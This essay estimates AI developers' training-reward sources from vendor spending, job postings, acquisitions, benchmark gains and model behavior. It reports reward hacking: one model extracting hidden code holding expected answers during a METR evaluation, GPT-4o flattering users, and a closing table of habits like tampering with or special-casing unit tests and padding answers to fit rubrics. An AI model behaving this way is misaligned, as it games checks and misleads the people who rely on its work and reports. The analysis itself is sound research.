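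The vendors' income provides another check. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) reports that Mercor, which supplies expert-made training data, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91 percent of it from model developers. Together, then, developers paid Mercor about $560 million in six months for all kinds of work. To reach $1 billion in a year, Anthropic would have had to spend an average of $500 million every six months on environments alone. SemiAnalysis believes that Anthropic was buying from more than a dozen environment companies, so it could have spent that much.

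Wong reports second-hand, in *The data industry is still immature*, that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year in total, and more than $1 million on a single environment. The second figure is over three times the highest price in Barber and Denain's interviews, but the two may count different things. For example, a $300,000 copy of Slack with 350 tasks at $2,000 each would cost $1 million. A total in the hundreds of millions fits the other clues somewhat better than the full billion, but the evidence is too loose to exclude either.

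Estimates for Chinese developers are no firmer. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) repeats a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms. Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs, who had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, and it includes no separate amount for environments. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu about the data trade, puts China's entire budget for advanced training data at no more than about 2 billion yuan (less than $300 million). The two estimates conflict unless Huxiu's leaves out foreign vendors or simpler kinds of labeling.

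### From a purchase to a reward

Even an exact budget would not show how a developer used the environments it bought. Developers use environments for RL, but also to test finished models and to produce successful attempts that a later model learns to imitate. One startup employee told Barber and Denain that requests for RL outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to 1. Nobody gave a similar ratio for RL and imitation, and one founder said it would be "pretty hard to answer" how customers divide their use between the two. Another founder said that developers behind the frontier tend to favor imitation because large-scale RL is hard to set up. So if a leading developer and a trailing one spent the same amount on environments, the leader probably used them more for RL.

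Even when developers use purchased tasks for RL, the invoice seldom shows how the tasks are graded. A program can check whether an expense report reached the right database with the right total, but slides made from a short brief are more likely to be graded by a model with a rubric. Both are office workflows, and one vendor may sell them in the same package. The growth of office tasks is therefore evidence that developers are training on simulated office work, but outsiders can infer little from it about the balance between closed verifiers and model graders.

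Spending is also a poor measure of how much a reward source influences a model. Mercor reported that training an open Qwen model on 1,928 tasks raised the model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks from 16 to 27 percent. At the usual prices, those 1,928 tasks would cost about $390,000 to $3.9 million, less than half a percent of the budget Anthropic discussed. The result comes from the company that sells the tasks, but it shows how a purchase too small for outsiders to notice could change a model's behavior in one area.

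Other purchases may have no influence. The Huxiu account describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through several layers of subcontractors, until the price was 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The supplier annotated the first 5 percent carefully and padded the rest. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many environments are buggy imitations of websites and useless for training. Buyers try to catch bad data by training a model with and without a vendor's data and comparing the results, but an outsider who sees only the payment can't do this.

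In-house work adds the opposite error, because a lab can add training tasks without paying a vendor. One founder described "substantially more in-housing" as labs built their own data teams. This lets them avoid the vendor's profit margin and keep their training priorities secret. After Meta took a large stake in the data company Scale AI, several rival labs mostly stopped buying from Scale. SemiAnalysis attributes this to their wish to hide from Meta which data they wanted most. Developers evidently think a full list of their purchases would reveal a lot about their plans, even if their total spending doesn't.

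### When spending falls

High spending on environments is good evidence that a developer does a lot of training in sandboxes. Outsiders already knew that every leading developer does some, so they learn only about the amount from spending.

Falling spending is much harder to interpret, because a developer can reuse an environment for years. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train its ChatGPT agent, at a one-time cost of about $2 million per hundred, and that developers reuse such copies for later models. Spending could drop to zero the next year while training on the copies continued. Lower prices may also reduce spending. SemiAnalysis thinks that Anthropic supports many small vendors partly to turn environments into a cheap commodity, and that investors in those vendors pay some of the cost.

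Quality and security problems can interrupt purchases too. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that Chinese developers have begun to calculate the return on each purchase and to blacklist suppliers whose data is a mess. It also says Meta suspended its work with Mercor after 4 terabytes of data leaked.

A move toward live-use rewards could also reduce spending on environments, since a loop like Cursor's needs almost none. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 percent of developers moving toward live use would cut their environment spending in a given year, and that 50 percent of the others would cut it for other reasons. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, so a cut would raise the probability an outsider assigns to such a move from 20 percent to only 23 percent. A cut would be stronger evidence if the developer also kept its in-house environment team the same size and started offering customers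 discounts in exchange for data.

### Purchases that blur the line

Some vendors sell records of real people at work. *AI 数据公司凶猛* reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $140 to $420) for one record of a user's behavior, and around 10,000 yuan for a record of every step in a work session. When the founder of one profitable app asked a friend at DeepSeek for technical advice, the friend suggested selling the app's data instead. A developer could train a model to imitate such records or use them to create new tasks. It could also train a reward model on the users' reactions, but this would not strictly be a live-use reward, because the users would have been reacting to another company's product.

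Other vendors advertise environments built on real events. TrustList's *Reific* (2026) describes a startup whose environments feed the model changing data from bioreactors, wind farms and GPU clusters, and grade it by what happened. E.env's *Environments for intelligence that adapts* advertises trading tasks built from real market data, with rewards that can arrive 96 hours after a decision.

Whether this counts as a real-world outcome reward depends on when the outcome happens. If the environment replays last year's records from a wind farm, the model's choices can't affect the outcome, and the grader works like any other closed verifier with a known answer. If the model trades in today's market, the score depends on events the developer doesn't control. The term "market-derived" could describe either a replay or live trading. An outsider can look for a delay of real hours between action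 and score, because a replay can compress 96 hours into a few seconds.

### A coding scheme for job postings

Job postings are public, and developers have to describe the work accurately enough to attract the right people. Social scientists already extract data from such postings. In *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025) used software to match more than 155 million American job ads to a standard list of work tasks, then tested its accuracy on ads it had not seen. That list covers the whole economy and changes slowly, so identifying reward sources requires a new set of categories.

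| Code | Duties that qualify | Similar duties that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Closed verifier | Writing tests or checkers that score a model in training | Testing the company's own software |
| Model grader | Writing rubrics or improving a model that scores training attempts | Writing rubrics only to evaluate finished models |
| Preference reward | Collecting comparisons or training a reward model on them | Writing example answers |
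| Live-use reward | Turning users' edits, ratings or replies into a training score | Product analytics, surveys and A/B tests |
| Real-world outcome reward | Feeding sales or experimental results into training | Supporting customers, or running a laboratory with no link to training |
| Sandbox, grader unstated | Building RL environments or tasks | Building simulators for customers |
| Human data, use unstated | Recruiting or managing people who label or write data | Ordinary recruiting |

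A posting qualifies for one of the first five codes only if its listed duties mention both where the score comes from and its use in training. "Analyze user feedback to improve our models" fails this test because the improvement might be new product features. The coder ignores the job title. If a qualifying posting names several sources, the coder splits one point equally among them. All other postings are coded "none".

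Two people should code each posting separately, because raw agreement can be misleading when most postings are irrelevant. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of postings on which the coders agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose each coder marks 10 of 100 postings as relevant, but only 5 of them are the same. They agree on 90 postings, but they would agree on 82 by chance alone, so kappa is only 0.44, which suggests that the definitions are too vague.

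### The scheme applied to postings from March 2026

In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the open roles at four developers in early March 2026. They sorted roles by business function, not by reward source, and gave exact counts for only some groups. The results below come from applying the reward-source scheme to the duties they describe.

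| Developer | Group of roles | Number | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Environment Scaling: builds RL environments and manages vendors | Not given | Sandbox, grader unstated |
| Anthropic | Universes: builds very realistic, long tasks for training agents | Not given | Sandbox, grader unstated |
| OpenAI | Synthetic RL: self-play, simulators and synthetic feedback | Not given | Unclear |
| xAI | Human data | 27 | Human data, use unstated |
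| Google DeepMind | Dedicated human labelers | 0 | None |

None of the four groups with open roles can be matched to a single reward source. OpenAI's group, which covers self-play and synthetic feedback, is the hardest to match. In self-play, a model competes against copies of itself, and if the game's rules determine the winner, the reward comes from a closed verifier. "Synthetic feedback" sounds more like a model grader, but it could also mean a score the model gives itself. xAI's 27 roles could involve comparing answers, writing rubrics, producing examples to imitate, or all of these.

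No group matches the codes for live-use or real-world outcome rewards. That is only slight evidence against their use, because Denain and Hutcheson weren't looking for signs of these rewards, and their summary would not have shown a single posting within a large research category. Jobs helping customers adopt AI made up 11 percent of Anthropic's open roles and 17 percent of OpenAI's. People in these jobs see how models perform in real businesses, but the jobs would still get the code "none" unless their duties included sending the results back to training.

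The clearest finding is that Anthropic wanted people to build realistic settings for training agents on long tasks. The length of the tasks is relevant to the argument about long-run goals, even though the settings are simulated.

The sample was nine months old by December 2026. Epoch AI's daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, last updated on November 25, would allow a newer count for those two companies. A third developer's postings would have to come from its own website.

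Job postings from Chinese developers provide a larger and slightly newer sample, but with a similar gap. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers six companies in June 2026 and records which product areas each was hiring for. Five had roles in coding, and five had roles in role-play or companion apps. Closed verifiers suit coding, and people's reactions matter a great deal in a companion app, so these areas suggest where to look for each reward. The product area alone isn't enough to classify the reward source, since a developer can also use a model grader to train a companion.

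### Repeated postings, vague titles and lag

The total number of open roles is uncertain. Denain and Hutcheson found 21 chip-related roles at OpenAI and put them at 3 percent of its listings, which implies about 700 at OpenAI alone. Lindsay, in *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, counted 708 at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind combined. The counts come from different times, and different rules for duplicates could explain part of the gap, since one vacancy may appear once for each city. When Wu and colleagues mapped postings by city, they split each one equally among its locations so that it still counted once. A coder should also count each vacancy once, and merge postings that a company removes and reposts.

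Even a carefully deduplicated list counts postings rather than hires, and one posting for a research engineer can lead to ten hires or none. The numbers are also small, since research made up 7 percent of OpenAI's listings, or about 50 roles. If 2 of those mentioned live-use rewards one month and 4 did the next, the change wouldn't show that OpenAI's interest had doubled.

Job titles often reveal very little about which reward sources a developer uses. refresh.cv's *Anthropic open jobs*, a third-party list, includes "Research Scientist, Life Sciences (Computational)". Someone in that job might design a reward based on experiments, write biology questions with known answers, or do research with no connection to training. An archive of job postings is useful for classifying jobs only if it keeps the full list of duties, and even that list may be vague if the developer wants to hide its plans.

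The number of roles also depends on how a developer organizes its work. xAI advertised for human data workers because it keeps much of that work in-house, while its rivals tend to use vendors or hire less visibly. SemiAnalysis reported in January that OpenAI was building its own human data team, but Denain and Hutcheson found no dedicated labeler roles there in March. The team may have been recruiting through other channels, or it may have been hiring managers instead of labelers. Training on live use, as Cursor does, requires a few good engineers and many users, so comparing role counts would make live-use rewards look much less important than human labeling even if both influenced the model equally.

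Hiring affects released models only after a delay, because the company has to fill the role, the new employee has to build something, and a model has to train on it. A job posting for a new team is therefore probably better evidence about models a year later than about the current one. Postings for an established team are evidence about both, but outsiders can't always tell whether a team is new. A team with many vacancies may be large and growing, or may not exist yet. Dated archives of postings help, since a team name that has appeared for two years is unlikely to be new.

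### What acquisitions and partnerships give access to

An acquisition can give a developer access to a reward signal that it could not easily buy separately. This access doesn't prove that the developer trains models on the signal, and most deals also have an ordinary commercial purpose.

In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. Riley (2026), in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, explains that Deeptune supplies the simulated software, while Mercor's network of experts writes the tasks and the verifiers. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, argued that a model can now learn "almost any task that can be clearly defined and scored", and that the shortage is therefore in environments. The deal is good evidence that a major vendor expected strong demand for sandboxed office work, but it doesn't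 show any one developer's mix of reward sources. It may even make purchases harder to interpret, because a payment to Mercor can now cover human labels, rubrics, simulated software or a combination of these.

Investments by individuals are even weaker evidence of which reward sources labs use. Bespoke Labs, another maker of environments, raised $40 million from funds and from insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026). Those insiders probably know what their employers need, but they may have invested only because they expect the startup to grow.

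SpaceX's purchase of Cursor is more informative because it gave a model developer access to a large stream of programmers' reactions. The companies' earlier partnership had already led to training on Cursor's logs, but not to any announced reward based on live use. SpaceX also gained customers, engineers and a popular product, any of which could have justified the deal.

By contrast, a developer that bought a defunct software company with no customers would almost certainly be after closed verifiers, if it wanted the company for training at all. SemiAnalysis believes that some buyers of failed startups want only the private code. A buyer can turn past bug fixes into training tasks, as DeepSeek did with public code, although the yield is low. The public project SWE-rebench got 21,336 usable tasks from about 450,000 proposed code changes, or just under 5 percent. Private code is especially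 useful because models are unlikely to have seen the solutions in pretraining.

Partnerships with active software firms are harder to classify. Barber and Denain mention Anthropic's work with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's with Shopify and Stripe. They don't know the terms, but think the software firms probably often help create environments or tasks. Shopify could also tell OpenAI whether a customer completed a purchase and later returned the goods, which OpenAI could use as a real-world outcome reward. But OpenAI would have reason to work with Shopify even without such data, because it wants people to shop through ChatGPT. Contract terms that let a developer train on completed orders would be much better evidence than the partnership itself.

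The absence of a partnership means little for a company that owns the software. Google has its own spreadsheet, document and email applications, and can observe how hundreds of millions of people use them. SemiAnalysis expected Google to train Gemini on that behavior eventually, but thought internal politics might be a bigger obstacle than the technology.

### Physical laboratories

Laboratory experiments are the most direct source of rewards from outside the sandbox. Periodic Labs, a startup, is building a large physical laboratory to use experimental results as rewards for its models. SemiAnalysis also reported in January 2026 that Google DeepMind planned to open an automated materials laboratory that year. Medra, another startup, wants to run experiments with robots and supply biological data to model developers.

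These projects are expensive for the number of rewards they produce. SemiAnalysis estimates that a single biological experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars. At $1,000 each, 64 attempts at one task would cost $64,000. A typical purchased task costs at most about $4,400, including the computing to train on it. At those prices, $100 million would pay for about 1,560 experimental tasks or at least 22,000 purchased ones. An estimate based on spending would therefore overstate the share of rewards that come from real-world outcomes, but it would miss rewards from live use almost completely.

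In practice, a developer would try to run fewer experiments. Periodic plans to test ideas in increasingly accurate simulators before taking any to the laboratory. Developers can also use rubrics to score the steps of a long experiment. Many of the rewards in a laboratory project may therefore come from simulators and model graders.

A laboratory may also supply no rewards. OpenAI has shown GPT-5 proposing changes to a biological procedure, receiving the results and trying again without human intervention. The model can do this by reading the results as new input, with no change to its weights. To establish that a laboratory is a reward source, an outsider would need a statement from the developer or a job posting whose duties connect experimental results to training.

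## Do gains on hard-to-check tasks point to new reward sources?

Benchmark results add to the evidence from purchases and job postings by showing where a developer's models improved. If a developer used only closed verifiers, its models should improve first and most at skills a program can check. Fast progress on other skills might therefore mean that the developer also used another reward source. Recent models have improved quickly at some work that no program can fully grade, which is fair evidence that developers don't rely on closed verifiers alone. It is much weaker evidence that they use rewards from users or real-world outcomes, because a model grader with a good rubric can produce the same gains inside a sandbox.

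The history of RL partly supports the argument. SemiAnalysis notes that developers began with mathematics because it is easy to grade, and later expanded to fields such as health care and financial modeling. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI progress sped up around 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

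### A scale of checkability

A task is highly checkable if work that passes a cheap automatic check is almost always good work. As a probability:

$$c = P(\text{an expert accepts the work} \mid \text{the work passes the check})$$

For a formal proof, $c$ is close to 1 because a computer verifies every step. It is slightly lower for a problem with a known numerical answer, since a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning.

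METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has come close to measuring $c$ for code. In its *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects and passed the tests written by the original human programmers 38 percent of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR staff then read 15 of the submissions and found that the projects could not have accepted any of them as they stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, too few for a reliable rate. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and staff guessed that each would take a person about 26 minutes to fix.

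METR (2026) later put the question to maintainers of such projects. According to a summary by daily.dev, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. They would have merged only about half of the patches that passed the tests, so $c$ was roughly 0.5. METR allowed for the maintainers' inconsistency by having them review human-written patches too. The share of patches they would merge may also have risen more slowly than the test scores, as expected if the models were trained on closed verifiers, but that finding is weaker. METR points out that the models had one attempt each, while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback.

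| Work | What a program can check | What it misses | Checkability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof or a final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a correct answer | Close to 1 |
| Coding | Whether the tests pass | Readability, documentation, damage elsewhere | About 0.5 in large, strict projects |
| Office work | Totals, formulas, file formats | Whether a client would find the slides useful | Lower, and very different from task to task |
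| Research judgment | Little until the results arrive | Whether the question was worth asking | Low for months, then higher |
| Writing | Length, spelling, required facts | Whether it is any good | Lowest |

Only the figure for coding comes from a measurement; the other placements are judgments. Research and writing are hard to check for different reasons. A research direction eventually succeeds or fails, so a developer willing to wait could use the result as a real-world outcome reward. A short story has no such result and can only be judged by whether readers like it.

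### Measuring the gap between two kinds of task

Percentage points are a poor way to compare gains, because a model that already scores 90 percent can gain at most 10. Log-odds remove this ceiling. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm:

$$L(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A rise from 90 to 97 percent is a smaller gain in percentage points than a rise from 30 to 45 percent (7 versus 15), but a larger one in log-odds (1.28 versus 0.65). The odds go from 9 to about 32 in the first case and from 0.43 to 0.82 in the second. Small point gains near the bottom of the scale can also be large in log-odds. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) mentioned findings that AI was failing at more than 95 percent of remote freelance projects. An improvement from 2 to 5 percent on such work would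 look trivial, but it is a gain of 0.95 in log-odds.

Scores near the ceiling are also noisy. For two scores on a benchmark of $n$ tasks, the standard error of the gain is approximately

$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{n\,p_1(1-p_1)} + \frac{1}{n\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

With 100 tasks, the standard error of the gain in log-odds is 0.67 for the rise from 90 to 97 percent and 0.30 for the rise from 30 to 45. Doubling each gives a rough 95 percent margin, so the rise from 90 to 97 could be zero, even though it is the larger gain in log-odds, while the rise from 30 to 45 probably isn't. Wrong answer keys add to the uncertainty at high scores, because even a few may account for most of the remaining failures. Scores of exactly 0 or 100 percent have infinite log-odds, so the usual fix is to add half a success and half a failure before calculating.

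Outsiders should compare successive models from one developer. Different developers may give their models different tools or let them think for different lengths of time, and either can affect a score as much as a change in rewards. Even for one developer, a one-point gain on one benchmark may not reflect the same improvement as a one-point gain on another. If all the tasks in a benchmark are about equally hard, a small improvement in the model can raise the score from near zero to near 100, while scores rise slowly on a benchmark with a wide range of difficulty. It is therefore better to follow the same two benchmarks across at least three models and look for a change in the ratio of their gains. If scores on office work used to rise half as fast as scores on mathematics and now rise twice as fast, the training has probably changed.

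### Gains on checkable tasks

QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the revised version of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5 percent, so the gain is about 6.6 in log-odds. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the model has to discover, and it is scored by a program. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found that frontier models scored under 1 percent in March 2026. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 percent on the standard setup, a gain of more than 5.4 in log-odds.

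*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures model performance on checkable work, mostly software, using time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizons METR measures are doubling about every 3.6 months, and those of public models now reach up to 27 hours.

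Horizons convert into log-odds, because METR fits a curve of this form to each model's results:

$$L = \beta \log_2\frac{h}{t}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ is the curve's slope. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 59 minutes at 50 percent success and 15 minutes at 80 percent, which implies a slope of about 0.7. If newer models have similar slopes, each doubling of the horizon adds about 0.7 to the log-odds of success on a task of fixed length.

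Cheating can inflate scores on checkable tasks. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted such attempts as successes. An outsider who counted them would overstate how far checkable skills are ahead of hard-to-check ones.

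### Gains on tasks that need a judge

The best-known test of office work is GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations, and its tasks include preparing a tax return for a fictitious person and making slides for a resort, according to SemiAnalysis. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped create the tasks. Expert graders compare the model's work with a human professional's, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins or ties.

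OpenAI published scores on GDPval and on two automatically graded benchmarks for both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.2, from that December.

| Benchmark | How the score arises | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software tests | 74.9% | 80.0% | 5.1 | 0.29 |
| FrontierMath, easier tiers | Known answers | 26.3% | 40.3% | 14.0 | 0.64 |
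| GDPval | Human experts | 38.8% | 70.9% | 32.1 | 1.35 |

The office work improved most, the opposite of what we would expect from training on closed verifiers alone. But if faulty tests made 15 percent of SWE-bench Verified impossible to pass, its gain would be 0.77 of the possible improvement instead of 0.29. GDPval may also overstate the gain, because a little extra polish can decide many comparisons between nearly equal pieces of work. The figures are a year old and compare only two models.

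More recent evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, which estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, which is a gain of 1.05 in log-odds. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent, a gain of 1.28. METR's rate of doubling implies a gain of about 1.4 on checkable tasks over the same seven months. On this rough comparison, messy work inside a company improved almost as fast as tasks with automatic checks.

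Ramez Naam, a technology commentator, reads the same data much more pessimistically in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Naam compared estimates of the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time. Those derived from METR's benchmark were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at METR's rate. The comparison relies on reconstructed task lengths rather than METR's direct measurements of each model, but a large gap in task length is plausible and doesn't contradict fast growth since March.

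The gap in level may have little to do with checkability, though. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model. A program can test such code for correct output and speed, while monitoring a training run takes some judgment about what looks wrong. If checkability alone determined success, the agents would probably have done better on the code. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the low figure as a stumble on core software engineering, which suggests that difficulty mattered more.

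Another weakness of OpenAI's trend is that researchers choose which tasks to delegate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier installment from September, reports that agents were taking on more complex tasks over time, which would hide some of the improvement. Staff may also have learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, which would exaggerate the improvement. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue, so the figures cover little of the judgment at the hard end of the scale.

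METR tests that judgment more directly. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no earlier public model had. But on an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on both kinds of work. One test was a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, which a program can score. The other used a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but limited that conclusion to verifiable tasks.

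For its November report, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR staff considered none of the designs useful but rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These labels show improvement, but nobody can convert them into log-odds, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

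Evidence on writing is the thinnest of all, since many public benchmarks of open-ended writing use a language model as the judge.

### Can closed verifiers explain the gains by themselves?

A model that learns to plan and check its work on mathematics problems may also write better reports. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) evaluated more than 20 open-weight models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not carried their gains into other areas. Huan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. The version trained with RL also improved in other areas, while the version trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities. Gains from training with closed verifiers can therefore carry over to other tasks, but many of the other tasks in the study also had known answers, so the study is weaker evidence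 about transfer to writing or judgment.

DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper on R1 comes closer to a direct test because it gives scores before and after each of two RL stages with different rewards. Problems in AIME, a mathematics competition, have known answers. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard, a language model compares answers to open-ended requests. Gains in log-odds are in brackets.

| RL stage | AIME | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
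|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, with automatic rewards | 59.0% to 74.0% (+0.68) | 50.1% to 55.8% (+0.23) | 77.0% to 73.2% (−0.20) |
| Mixed, with reward models added | 78.1% to 79.8% (+0.10) | 62.1% to 87.6% (+1.46) | 75.6% to 92.3% (+1.35) |

Automatic rewards raised one of the two open-ended scores by a third as much as they raised the mathematics score, and slightly lowered the other. The open-ended scores rose steeply only when the rewards changed. We would expect this pattern if uneven gains point to new reward sources, and in this case outsiders know what the rewards were. But the evidence comes from only one model from early 2025, and a stronger model might transfer more of its gains to open-ended tasks.

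If transfer worked about as well for OpenAI as it did for DeepSeek, it could not explain why GPT-5.2's gain on GDPval was twice its gain on FrontierMath. It could more easily explain the results on research tasks, where hard-to-check work seems to have improved slightly less than checkable work.

Better pretraining is another possible cause, since a model that has learned more from its text can improve at everything without any change in its rewards. SemiAnalysis reports that the GPT-5 series shares one base model, which would rule out this cause for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. That claim may be too strong, because OpenAI lists a knowledge cutoff for GPT-5.2 almost a year later than GPT-5's, so the newer model must have trained on some additional text. However, better pretraining would not obviously explain why office work improved more than mathematics.

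### Rubrics and the taste of the judge

A rubric turns an expert's judgment into a score that a developer can calculate thousands of times a day. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) trained a model on medical and scientific questions, using a checklist for each one. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, its best method scored roughly 30 percent higher, in relative terms, than training with a grader that gave a single overall rating. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang et al., 2025) used rubrics on tasks that are harder to check. With about 5,000 training examples, it raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's results on open-ended benchmarks by 5.2 percent without reducing its reasoning ability. The largest gains were in the humanities.

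Neither experiment used a reward from a live product or a real-world outcome, so a developer can improve a model's writing and professional advice without such rewards. This partly answers a question METR raised in 2025 about how far model judges could replace automatic checks on messier tasks.

Rubrics are a particularly plausible explanation for the GDPval result. SemiAnalysis says the professionals developers hire to write training rubrics are the sort of people who would help build a test like GDPval. It also attributes the improvements companies advertise in making slides and spreadsheets directly to additional RL, and OpenAI advertised improvements in both when it launched GPT-5.2. The heavy spending on simulated office work is another reason to expect sandboxed training in this area.

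Some gains may come only from bias in the model that judges the benchmark. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models such as GPT-4 scored their own summaries above other texts that people considered equally good. If a developer trains with a model grader and a benchmark uses a similar model as its judge, the score can rise because both models favor the same phrasing or structure. HealthBench could have this problem because a language model applies its doctors' rubrics. Part of the gain of 1.35 in the second row of the DeepSeek table may also reflect how closely the reward resembled the test. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on choices made by DeepSeek-V3 rather than by people, and it asked for those choices in ArenaHard's prompt format.

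An outsider can test for shared taste between models by having human experts score a few hundred of the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the experts' scores improve half as much as the model judge's scores did, the judge's taste probably accounts for much of the difference. Human experts already produce GDPval's main scores, and METR's staff scored the evaluation designs, so shared taste between models can't explain either result.

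| Explanation | Pattern to expect | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from closed verifiers | Hard-to-check skills improve along with checkable ones, but less | Office work or writing improves while mathematics and coding stand still |
| Better pretraining | Broad gains, including in the model before RL | The same base model underlies both releases |
| Rubrics in a sandbox | Large gains on qualities that a checklist can name | Gains appear mainly in qualities that experts can't specify in advance |
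| Shared taste | Gains that a model judge sees and people don't | Blind human experts see the same gain |

### What would favor open-world signals?

Users of a real product reward some things that no sandbox contains, so the gains that best indicate training on user feedback would appear only in that product. Suppose a company's coding model got better at producing edits that its own customers keep, but showed no gain on the same kinds of requests in a rival's software or according to independent reviewers. Transfer from other tasks or better pretraining would probably improve those results too. Training in a sandboxed copy of the product could produce the same pattern, so the outsider would also want to know whether the company had built one.

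The comparison needs ordinary users and experts to judge answers to the same set of requests. If users prefer the new model's answer to the old one's 60 percent of the time, its advantage is 0.41 in log-odds. If experts choose each equally often, the advantage among them is zero, and training has improved something that users like and experts don't value. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 came close to this. Users in A/B tests seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. But paid reviewers can share the tastes of ordinary users, so outsiders can't use this difference alone to distinguish a live-use reward from a preference reward.

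Timing can help distinguish live-use rewards from hired reviewers and rubrics. A developer can collect live-use rewards for a feature only after people start using it, but it can hire reviewers or write rubrics months earlier. If a company launched a tool for lawyers in March and a similar one for accountants in September, and its models improved more at legal work than at accounting only between those dates, live use would become a more likely cause. However, the company might also have bought more legal tasks because the product was selling, which would produce the same timing.

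Rewards based on real-world outcomes should instead improve results in ways that experts can't recognize in advance. A model trained on sales figures might write advertisements that sell more, even though marketing professionals rate them no higher. The model could not improve this way until the sales figures came in, unless the developer had trained it on old records.

No published result clearly shows such a pattern. Cursor's A/B test comes closest, but Cursor had already disclosed the live-use reward. It didn't report how the same checkpoints performed outside its product, so outsiders can't tell whether the gain was limited to the product.

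## Can a model's behavior show how it was rewarded?

Anyone who can use a released model can look for behavioral signatures, which are habits that one reward source makes more likely than others do. Experiments show that exploitable rewards can reliably produce such habits. Inferring the reward from a habit is much harder, because several sources can produce the same habit and some habits don't come from rewards. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025, people noticed within days, but they learned which reward had contributed to it only because OpenAI told them.

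### Which habits to expect

| Reward source | Expected signature | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Closed verifier (unit tests) | Code that special-cases the tests or tampers with them | Experiments |
| Closed verifier (right-or-wrong scoring) | Confident guesses instead of "I don't know" | Arithmetic, but conjecture for released models |
| Preference reward | Flattery and easy agreement | Some experimental evidence |
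| Model grader | Padded answers, organized like a rubric | Mostly conjecture |
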